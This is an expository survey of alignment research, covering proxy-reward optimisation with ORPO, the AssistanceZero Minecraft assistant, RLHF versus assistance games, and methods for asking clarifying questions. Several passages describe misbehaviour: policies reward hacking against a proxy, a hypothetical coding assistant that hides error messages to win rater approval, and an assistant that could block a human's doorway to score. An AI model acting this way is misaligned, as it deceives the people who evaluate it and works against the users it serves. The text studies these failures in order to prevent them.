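In the pandemic test, ORPO finished below the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under the definition in the paper that introduced ORPO. With the better-trained discriminator it scored −11.06, so the poor estimate was probably the cause. ORPO did better than the robust method on the true reward in three of the five environments. The robust method does better in the worst case, but its worst-case figures are all negative. Neither method could therefore guarantee an improvement on the reference policy in any of these tests, although most of the policies did improve on it.

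Some of these worst cases involve true rewards that no designer would hold. A second version of the robust method considers only true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Liu and colleagues tried it in two environments, and its worst case was positive in both, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When they recalculated the worst case using the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy lacked, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Missing features had already caused problems for inverse reward design and the obedient robots.

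### Choosing r and the reference policy

Both methods need a value for r, which depends on the unknown true reward. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every environment except the chatbot. Their robust policies beat the reference policy on true reward in only 13 of the 36 cases. ORPO, with its penalty set from the same values of r, did so in 15. In the tomato environment, ORPO never scored above 0.84, although the original study reported about 8 to 8.6 at similar penalty strengths. The results seem to depend heavily on implementation details.

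Liu and colleagues chose among the nine values of r without using the true reward, by picking the policy with the best worst case. The selected policies beat the reference policy in all five environments. But assuming a higher r makes the same policy look safer. One traffic policy had a worst case of −2,795 with an assumed r of 0.1 and −22 with 0.9, so the rule can favour too much trust in the proxy.

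A designer could also estimate r from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour labelled with the true reward. With 100 independent examples and a measured correlation of 0.8, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. A cautious designer would use 0.72, and a proxy gain of 1 would then be safe only up to a divergence of about 2.05 instead of 2.78. But the labels would have to be reliable, and if people supply them, they reintroduce the errors in human judgement that made the proxy unreliable.

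The choice of reference policy matters just as much. The guarantee is only relative to that policy, so a policy that beats a poor one may still be poor. If the reference policy is already close to the best possible policy, any policy with a positive guarantee is at least as close. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward also depends on the reference policy. Average speed is a good proxy when cars drive as people do, but it might not correlate with short commutes if drivers often parked on ramps. The divergence is infinite for any policy that does something the reference policy never does, so the method rules out unfamiliar benefits as well as dangers, much as the cautious robot in Lavaland would have avoided a pot of gold.

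### When the optimiser is very capable

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* analyses what happens without any such restraint, when a system knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. Its main theorem is that the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward for the result to stay above a safety threshold. Here p is a capable system's chance of deliberately bringing about the outcome it can most reliably achieve, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

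With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.01 for optimising an unrelated reward, and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical photograph takes up. The paper's own estimate for a coding agent is millions or billions of terabytes, because it assumes that identifying one safe outcome could take terabytes, about as much as describing that outcome in full. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, identifying one would take only about ten bits. The argument depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare. It also depends on the main theorem's assumption that knowledge about one outcome doesn't carry over to others.

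The paper also proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than the best policy chosen without any information, unless the candidates for that policy are all equally good. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the right amount of optimisation. Staying close to a reference policy and stopping training early both limit optimisation, but they also limit how useful the system can become. The paper suggests that a system might avoid this limit by continuing to learn people's preferences while it acts, so that its objective is no longer fixed.

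## 2024 to 2025: learning to help with unknown building goals in Minecraft

An assistance game leaves the objective open in this way, because the assistant keeps learning the reward while it acts. But researchers had solved only tiny games with fewer than 20 possible goals, such as a handful of recipes. Larger games looked too hard to solve, because the assistant has to plan under great uncertainty and needs an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues took on both problems in a building game with an enormous number of possible goals. They presented a first version at a workshop in 2024, when they had tested their assistant only with simulated humans. The talk *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, 2025) and the full paper of the same year added a study with people.

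### A house that only the human can see

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each of its 1,100 locations holds one of ten block types, one of which is air. At each step a player can wait, move in one of six directions, break a block or place one. The list of actions is long because placing a block requires both a location and a type. It has over 20,000 entries, which seem to include handing blocks to the other player, an action that matters only in a variant where blocks are scarce. In this version the supply of blocks is unlimited, so the assistant can't help just by fetching materials. Players can reach only nearby locations, so most actions are unavailable at any given moment.

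The reward parameters θ specify the house the human wants by giving a block type for every location. The houses come from an earlier project that asked people to build any house they liked in Minecraft, and Laidlaw's team scaled down the larger ones to fit. The team estimated that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The task is easier than that number suggests, because nearly all of those arrangements are random heaps of blocks. Real houses have flat walls and repeated materials, so the first few blocks of a wall are good evidence about the rest.

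Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the world s into the house θ. The reward for a step is the fall in this distance:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

A correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, whichever player places it. Moving and waiting earn nothing. The formula printed in the paper has its two terms reversed, but the text makes clear which values are intended.

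Games can last 1,500 steps, but the discount factor is 0.95, so a reward 20 steps away counts for about 0.36 of its value and one 50 steps away for less than 0.08. The assistant therefore has a reason to get correct blocks in place soon, but little reason to gather information that would help only much later.

The assistant can help with some tasks while knowing hardly anything about the goal. For example, it can start digging inside a foundation once the human has outlined it. It needs much more specific information to help with decorations.

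### Why PPO learns to do almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues began with a fixed human model trained to imitate recorded players, like the one in the 2019 cooking study, and used PPO to train an assistant for it. The assistant easily learned to build a house that it could see, but it learned to build little or nothing when the house was hidden.

The reward explains this. If a wrong block loses as much reward as a right one gains, a block is worth placing only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so early on it learns most clearly that building loses reward and waiting doesn't. Once it stops building, it gets no more experience of which blocks are right. The rest of the reward signal is noisy because it includes the human's blocks, which the assistant influences only indirectly, and because even sensible guesses are sometimes wrong.

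The table gives averages over 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not met in training. "Actions" counts only placing and breaking blocks.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human model's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
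| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, without search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks removes some of the noise, but it also changes the assistant's incentives. Under the shared reward, the assistant gains nothing by placing a block that the human was about to place. It does gain if only its own blocks count, and the researchers warn that it might learn to prevent the human from building. For example, it could score well by standing in a doorway to keep the human out while it finished the room. The better PPO scores in the table are still poor, and they come from an objective that is undesirable for a real assistant.

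Giving PPO a separate task of predicting the house didn't help either. Across 21 combinations of settings, no PPO assistant built more than 7.2% of the house, and one did net damage equal to 14.4% of it.

### Adding predictions to a tree search

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO struggled because it had to learn both what the human wants and how to act on it from the same noisy reward. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns the two separately. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search.

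Monte Carlo tree search plans by simulating many possible sequences of moves from the current position. It records the average result of each move and uses more of the remaining simulations on moves that look promising. This requires knowing where each move leads and what reward it brings. The rules of Go specify both, but in an assistance game the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on θ, which the assistant can't see.

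AssistanceZero fills both gaps with predictions. A single network with memory reads the history of the game and produces four outputs, called heads:

| Head | What it outputs | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | a probability for each assistant action | the choices that the search made |
| Value | the expected total of later rewards | the total that followed in the game |
| Goal | a probability for each block type at each location | the actual house |
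| Human action | a probability for each thing the human might do next | what the human model did |

The goal head outputs a compressed form of the assistant's belief about θ. A full belief would need a probability for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, whereas the head gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, 11,000 in total. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of any single block, because the reward adds up block by block. They can't represent links between locations, such as the fact that the roof will be either all brick or all wood. But after the human places the first brick, the network predicts again from the longer history and can raise the probability of brick across the whole roof.

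During training the program knows the house, although the assistant's network never receives it as input, so it can check the predictions against the truth. It adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is the average over all steps of

λ₁ KL(search choices ‖ policy head)
+ λ₂ (predicted value − actual later reward)²
− λ₃ log p(θ | h)
+ λ₄ KL(p(θ | h) ‖ earlier prediction)
− λ₅ log p(aᴴ | h),

where h is the history and the λs are weights. The first term pulls the policy head towards the moves the search preferred, and the second corrects the value estimates. The third and fifth penalise the network for giving a low probability to the real house or to the human's real action. The fourth compares the goal prediction with the one the network made when it first played that step. It is there because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently.

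In a smaller test, removing the fourth term reduced the assistant's share of the building from 25% to 18%, although each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Removing the network's memory reduced the share to zero, as expected in a POMDP. PPO, however, had done slightly better without memory, presumably because it never learned to use it.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the human has laid a row of stone and begun to dig behind it. The assistant is deciding whether to dig too, add a stone to the row, or wait. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are those of the algorithm. The policy head gives the three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After 25 simulations, the search has tried them 17, 4 and 4 times. Their average results are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the worst result seen so far and 1 is the best.

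For the next simulation, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q is the average result so far, π the policy head's probability, N the total number of tries and N(a) the number for this move. With c = 1, which the researchers used, the scores are 0.84 for digging, 0.90 for the stone and 0.40 for waiting. The search tries the stone, although digging has the better average, because it has tested the stone less.

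The goal head gives an 80% probability that stone belongs in that location and 20% that the location should stay empty, so the expected reward for the stone is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Next, the search samples a move for the human from the human-action head, perhaps another stone further along. The network processes the history again with both simulated moves added and gives a 97% probability that the human's stone is correct, so its expected reward is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. The value head estimates the reward from all later moves at 5, or 4.75 after discounting. The simulation's total is 0.6 + 0.94 + 4.75 = 6.29, which the search includes in its average for extending the row. A later simulation that passes through the same point can go one step deeper.

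The search scores the assistant's stone using the belief about the person's goal, θ, from before the person's move, and scores the person's stone using the belief from after it. A person who places a stone probably wants one there, so the person's move is evidence that the stone is correct. The assistant's move isn't evidence of this, because the assistant chose it without knowing θ.

After 100 simulations, three moves might have been tried 70, 20 and 10 times. The algorithm raises these counts to the power 1.5 and rescales them into probabilities of 0.83, 0.13 and 0.04. It picks a move using these probabilities, which also become the policy head's next target. The real program first chooses the kind of action, then the location and block type.

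The search updates the assistant's imagined belief after each imagined human move, so unlike the QMDP approximation, it can take into account the information an action would reveal. The assistant might place a block it is unsure about partly to learn whether it is right, since the human will break it if it is wrong. Such experiments do little harm in this game because the players can undo any mistake in a few steps.

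Training took 500 rounds, each with 64 steps from 256 parallel games, or about 8.2 million steps. The researchers made this feasible by writing their own simulator, which runs around 100 times as fast as Minecraft. When they tested the assistant, they cut the search to 20 simulations per move, roughly what an older gaming graphics card could manage in real time. The assistant did equally well with no search (see the earlier table). Search is evidently most useful during training, where it finds better moves for the policy head to copy.

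With this assistant, the human model needed 42 fewer actions, and the pair still completed more of the house. The comparison with PPO is convincing, but only for that human model, which builds slowly and finishes just 71% of a house alone.

### Which simulated human to train with

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models to choose a better one. Two were trained to build for reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model had a bonus for randomness, which makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational.

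Three others were clones of real players. Their data came from 18 games by five people. Half of the games were solo, and in the other half an experienced player who couldn't see the house assisted. One clone learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both. Laidlaw and colleagues enlarged this small data set by randomly swapping block types. The clones did better with a memory, although the formal model assumes that the human acts only on the current state and θ. The researchers suggest that memory lets one network represent a mixture of people with different skill levels.

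The last three models used piKL, a method Jacob and others introduced in 2022. It runs a tree search on top of a clone. The search looks for actions that bring the house closer to completion, but the clone's probabilities keep its choices close to what a person would do. In effect, the model maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from human behaviour.

The table compares all eight models. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions when they play alone, so lower is better. The building speeds are for the model playing alone. The last column uses results from an appendix. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The column shows the median number of human actions, compared with 241 without an assistant.

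| Human model | Cross-entropy | Built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes | Median human actions with the resulting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 212 |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 13% | 58% | 204 |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 18% | 71% | 190 |
| Clone, both | 1.89 | 17% | 71% | 201 |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 40% | 82% | 181 |
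| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 42% | 92% | 176 |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 44% | 91% | 182 |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% | – |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the best clone typically gave a probability of about 15% to what the person actually did next, out of thousands of possibilities. For the PPO model, the typical probability was about 1 in 200,000. This is a poor result for the Boltzmann formula, which many of the earlier methods rely on. The formula could do better, though, because the researchers used only one setting for the amount of randomness, and a more random version would have been less confident in its wrong predictions.

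The clones predict single actions well but build too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate until the clone is in a situation that no recording covers. The piKL models predict slightly less accurately but build at about the same speed as people. The speeds match partly because the researchers considered building speed when choosing how closely piKL follows the clone. piKL built 60% of the house in five minutes with a looser setting and 36% with a tighter one.

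The last column matters most for an assistant, and the piKL models did best there too. But when the fast PPO model played the human, all eight assistants increased the number of actions it took, from 389 when it built alone to between 401 and 537. An assistant can therefore get in the way of a partner who behaves unlike a person, even if it trained with that partner.

For the remaining tests, the researchers used the assistant trained with the piKL human model built on all 18 games. That model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it never acts to teach the assistant. The assistant is an approximate best response to a fixed human, and the experiment leaves out the deliberate signalling that gave the best cooks in the small recipe games their advantage.

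### Imitating a human assistant instead

Many commercial assistants are first trained to imitate people, so Laidlaw and colleagues built two comparable ones for Minecraft. For the first, they had the clone play 10,000 games, removed the house from the records, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. This assistant acts when it is confident of what the builder will do next, like a code-completion tool. For the second, they trained the same network further to imitate the experienced human assistant in the recorded games, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They tried 540 combinations of settings to find the best version.

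| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human model's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The gap is far larger than the margins of error. However, the fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise for millions of steps with a simulated human and a known reward. Doing this well with only a few recordings of builders may be a strength of assistance games, but the comparison doesn't show how well imitation would work with many recordings of good assistants.

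It also leaves out RLHF, the method that assistance games are supposed to improve on. The researchers explain that standard RLHF has no second agent acting in the world, and that the usual comparisons would ask people to judge single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and people can't easily say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. The researchers add that fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models. These are fair reasons, but people could have compared longer stretches of play. The results show an advantage over imitation and PPO, but the claimed advantage over RLHF was not tested.

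### The study with people

Sixteen people then took part in a study, each assigned a different house from the test set. After a practice round, each person built their house four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human. The expert was Micah Carroll, the lead author of the 2019 cooking study. According to Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, participants saw the house as a transparent blueprint, but none of the assistants, including the human, had seen it before.

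People get faster when they build the same house repeatedly, so the order of the four conditions differed between participants in a balanced way. Nobody told them what kind of assistant they had. They rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on a human assistant | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
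| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero closed about 60% of the gap between the fine-tuned assistant and the expert. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with it than when they built alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). The paper shows the size of that reduction only in a plot, and an estimate from 16 people would be uncertain. The measure ignores walking and time, so an assistant that saved people blocks but kept getting in their way could still score well, though the ratings make this less of a concern.

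Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one game it had built the stone walls one block too high. The human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helped remove the rest. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. Breaking the block was evidence about θ, so the goal head lowered the probability of stone along the whole top row, and removing those blocks became the best move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot could be impossible to correct, but its players could only add blocks. In Minecraft, the human can break a wrong block at any time, which fixes the mistake and gives the assistant clear evidence about the goal.

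The study is small, and the assistant's model of human behavior was based on data from only five people. But it is the best evidence so far that an assistance game with a complex goal can produce an assistant that real people find useful. The houses were new to the assistant, and as far as the paper indicates, the participants were not the five people who supplied the data.

The result is hard to apply to other tasks because the goal was so well defined. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they pursue it. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person a blueprint, so they knew the reward and could use the recordings to train the model on how people act on a known goal. The training program also needed the true house to score every block and correct the goal head. Someone designing a real house doesn't start with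 a blueprint, and may change the plan after seeing the first wall. Training an assistant for that person would require a collection of realistic goals with recordings of people pursuing them, or a good substitute for that collection.

### Later work

The company Gensyn turned the research into an open-source demonstration called BlockAssist. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the assistant starts with only basic knowledge of the game's commands, and the system trains an updated version on a recording of each finished game. This could let an assistant learn an individual player's habits instead of relying on an average of five other people. Gensyn argues that the method scales better than RLHF because people produce the data by playing, but its announcement gives no figures for how much the assistant helps. Players still built a structure the program assigned, so the demonstration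 didn't test unknown rewards outside the laboratory either. PyPI (2025), the public index of Python software, dates the last release of a package with the paper's code to 27 October 2025. Gensyn's *BlockAssist (Paused)* states that the company no longer actively maintains the project.

*MindZero* (2026) includes a similar problem in a small grid task, where a simulated human carries one object to another. The helper keeps a probability for each possible pair of objects and scores an action by its average value over those pairs. It then goes for whichever object the human seems likely to leave until later. Hand-written rules make it yield to the human and keep paths clear, whereas the Minecraft assistant had to learn this behavior from the shared reward.

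*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) drops the fixed list of goals. It defines open-universe assistance games, in which the goals are sentences in ordinary language and can change during a conversation. The assistant keeps probabilities over these sentences, so a person can read its current estimate of their goals. Sentences are closer than blueprints to how people ask for help, but a sentence such as "make the house feel welcoming" doesn't determine which block earns a reward of +1. Laidlaw and colleagues also propose training language models through assistance games, which would require another way to judge whether the assistant has done what the person wanted.

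## 2018 to 2026: from reward models to language-model assistants

The Minecraft assistant inferred its user's goal while helping. Developers of commercial chatbots instead used RLHF, in which they first train a reward model and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued for this approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, and explained why they didn't choose assistance games.

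### Learning the goal first and pursuing it afterwards

Leike and colleagues split the problem into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. Their plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Someone who can't do a backflip can still recognise a good one, but a method that learns from demonstrations needs a teacher who can already do the task.

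The split also means that people don't have to rate every step the agent takes, which would be impractical with algorithms that need weeks of play to learn one Atari game. Developers can swap in a better agent and keep the reward model, or test the reward model by itself. Ibarz and others did the latter on nine Atari games in 2018. The learned reward tracked the real score well in some games, such as Beamrider and Q\*bert, and badly in others, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

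Chatbots suit this approach well because a rater can judge a whole answer at once and nobody has to model a second player. Training on text also gives language models a lot of information about what people want, which the game-playing systems of 2016 lacked.

Leike and colleagues argued that assistance games replace the problem of writing a reward function with the problem of writing a prior over reward functions, and that the assistant can only be as good as that prior. They also argued that computing the best pair of policies is unrealistic, because nobody can prescribe how the user should behave. In the best pair, the human might well begin by sending θ in some code, after which both players would know the reward. But people usually don't know all their preferences, and a person who could state their own θ could have given it to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

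The criticism of the prior is fair, but it also applies to reward models. A reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, and its architecture and training data determine how it scores everything else. This amounts to a prior, though one that is harder to see. The second criticism is strongest against the 2016 solution, in which a coordinator plans for both players. It is weaker against an assistant that computes a best response to a model of how people actually behave, as the Minecraft assistant did.

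Leike and colleagues kept two ideas from assistance games: an agent can work towards a reward it never observes directly, and a central problem is finding efficient ways for people to communicate what they want. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, from Google Research, starts from the second idea. It points out that people often have to supply rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what would help the agent. The paper proposes that the agent learn through interaction instead, as people do when they explain a task to each other and respond to each other's actions.

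### A pie with an unknown filling

Rohin Shah and others defended assistance games in a 2020 paper, *Benefits of assistance over reward learning*, which Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL. They compared two designs. In the first, one module works out what the person wants and passes its conclusion, including any uncertainty, to another module that acts on it. In the second, a single policy both learns and acts.

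In their main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot should make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie.

To calculate the plan's value, suppose Alice gets home in 60 minutes. The crust takes 30 minutes, and filling and baking the pie takes another 45. The right pie is worth 10, every minute Alice waits for it at home subtracts 0.1, and the three fillings are equally likely.

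| Plan | Minutes Alice waits | Value if a wrong pie is worth 2 | Value if a wrong pie is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and start at once | 15 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Wait, ask, then start | 75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Make the crust, ask, then add the filling | 45 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A robot that must finish learning before it acts can choose only the first two plans. It would guess even when Alice cares a great deal about the filling, because asking first delays everything. The combined policy can also choose the third plan. It asks if a wrong pie is worth less than 5.5 to Alice, because the answer then matters enough, and guesses if a wrong pie is worth more.

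Letting the two modules take turns, with ten steps of learning followed by ten steps of acting, doesn't solve the problem. The acting module still plans as if it will learn nothing more, so it has no reason to stop after making the crust. The learning module isn't told the upcoming actions, so it can't identify which questions are useful. Shah imagines a new household robot that asks what time its owner likes to eat, then what colour they would paint the house, and then where they would want to hide if aliens landed from Mars. Every answer would give the robot information about the owner's reward function, but most would never affect what it does.

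The combined policy can also learn from a person's ordinary actions in the middle of a task. If the robot sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. A robot using standard IRL would watch the person bake the whole pie and only help with the next one.

These results concern ideal policies. Shah told TalkRL that the paper examines whether the best behaviour under the mathematics is what people would want, not how to compute it. The objection about priors also remains, because the robot already has the three possible fillings and treats Alice's answer as reliable.

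Shah also distinguishes how developers train a system from what the system does. Training on human feedback could produce an assistant that makes the crust and then asks. On this view, RLHF and assistance games are not strict alternatives, because RLHF is a way of training, while assistance games mostly describe the behaviour that training should aim for.

### Deception, questions and models of people

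Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless present assistance games as a possible replacement for RLHF in training language models. They see two main faults in RLHF. It can reward an assistant for fooling its raters, they argue, citing a 2024 paper by Lang and others and the experiments by Williams and colleagues on simulated users. It also discourages the assistant from staying uncertain about what the user wants.

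Suppose an assistant has to repair a program, and the rater sees only the error messages. An honest repair works 60% of the time and otherwise leaves visible errors. If the assistant hides the error messages, the program always looks fine but works only 20% of the time. The rater approves 60% of honest repairs and every repair that hides errors, so optimising for approval teaches the assistant to hide them. A reward based on whether the program works would favour the honest repair.

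Standard RLHF for chatbots puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage because raters compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. A clarifying question's benefit comes in later turns, which the raters never see.

| | Reward model, then optimisation | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the evaluator | pays whenever it raises the rating | doesn't pay if the reward depends on the real outcome |
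| Clarifying questions | raters judge them before they have helped | earn their value through better actions later |
| What the designer must model | how people compare outputs | how people with each possible goal respond to anything the assistant does |

The benefits in the first two rows depend on the model of people in the last row. RLHF also needs a model of people, but the Boltzmann formula for choosing between two outputs assumes much less than a simulated person who can hold a conversation. If the simulated person is unrealistic, the assistant learns to help someone unlike real people, as some of the cooking assistants did.

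Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to build an assistance game for a language model. The human and the assistant take turns sending messages until the human ends the conversation, and the state consists of all the messages so far. The reward parameters θ come from a large collection of written descriptions of tasks people might want done. A language model, perhaps with extra training on real chats, simulates a user with one of these tasks. At the end, another language model reads the task description and judges whether the assistant completed it. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the program must pass. Some of the tests could be hidden from the simulated user, so that the assistant has an incentive to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed.

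Laidlaw and colleagues proposed this recipe as future work and did not test it. It would probably encourage the assistant to ask questions, because the reward arrives at the end of the conversation and many tasks are too complicated to describe in one message. Their argument about deception is weaker. They expect a judge as capable as the assistant to see through a trick that fools the simulated user, but a judge that reads only the conversation has no more access to the missing error messages than the rater did. Hidden tests would help because they check the program itself, but they would help just as much in ordinary reinforcement learning without an assistance game. The judge's score is also only a proxy for what the user wants, so optimising it hard enough could still lead to reward hacking.

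### Goals as a changing list of sentences

The recipe gives the simulated user one fixed task per conversation, whereas real users add requirements as they talk. Someone asks for cake ingredients, then mentions that the cake is vanilla and for twelve people, and adds "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* allows for this with open-universe assistance games, in which the set of goals can grow or shrink at every step. The reward is the number of active goals that the assistant has satisfied. Nobody has to list the possible goals beforehand, which partly answers Leike and colleagues' criticism of the prior.

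Exact inference over all possible sentences is infeasible, so a method called GOOD uses language models for each step. After each round of dialogue, one model call proposes new sets of goals, including goals the user has only hinted at. Other calls remove sets that no longer fit and rank the rest. A final call chooses an action, or continues the dialogue if the goals are still unclear.

An earlier version, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024), prompted a language model to play people with different goals and used the resulting likelihoods in Bayes' rule. The newer method repeatedly asks a model which of two goal sets is more likely, as in a tournament. A clear win adds two points to the winner's score α, and a clear loss adds two to the loser's score β. The method keeps a goal set if its average, α/(α + β), is high enough and the variance of the corresponding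 beta distribution is low enough. Three wins and one loss give an average of 6/8 = 0.75 and a variance of about 0.021. Six wins and two losses give the same average but a variance of about 0.011.

That number mostly reflects how consistently the model prefers one set to the others, rather than the probability that the user has the goal. The variance falls as the model makes more comparisons, even if the user hasn't said anything new.

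A separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, each with five possible answers, shows where the method is strong. In one version, the candidate goals were four rewordings of every answer, so the list always included the right one. In the other version, the system generated its own ten candidates. The two middle rows used GPT-5.4-mini.

| Method | Right answer on the list | System generates its own list |
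|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 100% | 33% |
| Ask the model for the most likely goal | 59% | 32% |
| Ask the model for a probability for each goal | 61% | 27% |
| Answer from the question, with no list of goals | – | 37% |

Comparing pairs is clearly the best way to pick the right goal from a list that contains it. When the list may not contain it, all the methods do about equally badly, since a three-point difference amounts to only one question. This looks like a new form of the old problem of the missing reward function, because the system can now write its own hypotheses but still can't choose one it hasn't generated.

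The main experiments covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming, with language models as both users and judges. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per round. This is a generous standard, because several versions competed with the baselines. The gaps were larger for the robot and for programming than for shopping, where many different baskets would satisfy the same person. GOOD also scored much higher on how well a reader could trace actions back to goals, but the baselines were bound to score lower because they had no list of goals. Human raters on a small sample ranked the methods much as the judge model did, with correlations of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot, but no real users worked with the system.

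### When a question is worth its cost

Several groups have trained models to ask better questions by simulating the rest of the conversation, as in STaR-GATE (Andukuri and others, 2024), a method by Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), and CollabLLM (Wu and others, 2025). All three reward a message, such as a question, for the quality of the responses that come after it, which is close to the method Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that such methods typically treat the burden a question places on the user as fixed. STaR-GATE and the method by Zhang, Knox and Choi also assume that the conversation ends as soon as the assistant commits to an answer.

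Their own method, REVOIR, needs no training. A language model proposes possible intentions behind the user's request and scores how well each fits the conversation. In their question-answering tests it kept five. It then writes several candidate questions, simulates the user's reply to each under the possible intentions, updates the scores, and estimates how good its next action would be. The value of asking is

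V_ask = E[value of acting after the reply] − cost of the question and the reply,

and the assistant asks only if this is more than the value of acting now.

Suppose a user asks when a film came out, and two films share the title. The assistant thinks the user means the newer one with probability 0.6. The right date is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking which film the user means subtracts 0.1. If the first answer is final, answering at once is worth 0.6 on average and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer, and doing so also subtracts 0.1, answering at once is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, so the assistant should guess. If the task is instead to send an email, with the same uncertainty, and undoing a mistake subtracts 0.5, acting at once is worth only 0.8, so the assistant should ask first. A rule that asks until uncertainty falls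 below some threshold would treat all three cases alike, because the uncertainty is the same in each.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with a simulated user on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. When the user could not correct the first answer, REVOIR gave more correct answers than agents that simply reasoned step by step. A version that asked the questions expected to reduce uncertainty most was about as accurate as REVOIR or slightly more so, but with GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on uncertainty needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When the user could correct answers, REVOIR was the most accurate method and, in tests with a smaller model, the only one that reduced the total number of questions and corrections.

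More reasoning did not make ordinary models better at this. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at any reasoning setting above "low", and its accuracy did not rise steadily with more reasoning. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The models seem to use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to one interpretation of the request, and use little of it to check whether that interpretation is right.

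In the second test, ADAPT, an assistant prepares meals for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With no examples in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of the preferences of people it had no data on. An assistant that always asked satisfied about as many, but asked roughly eleven times as many questions. With other people's preferences as examples in its prompt, REVOIR reached 56.0%. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44% and asked around five times as many questions as REVOIR.

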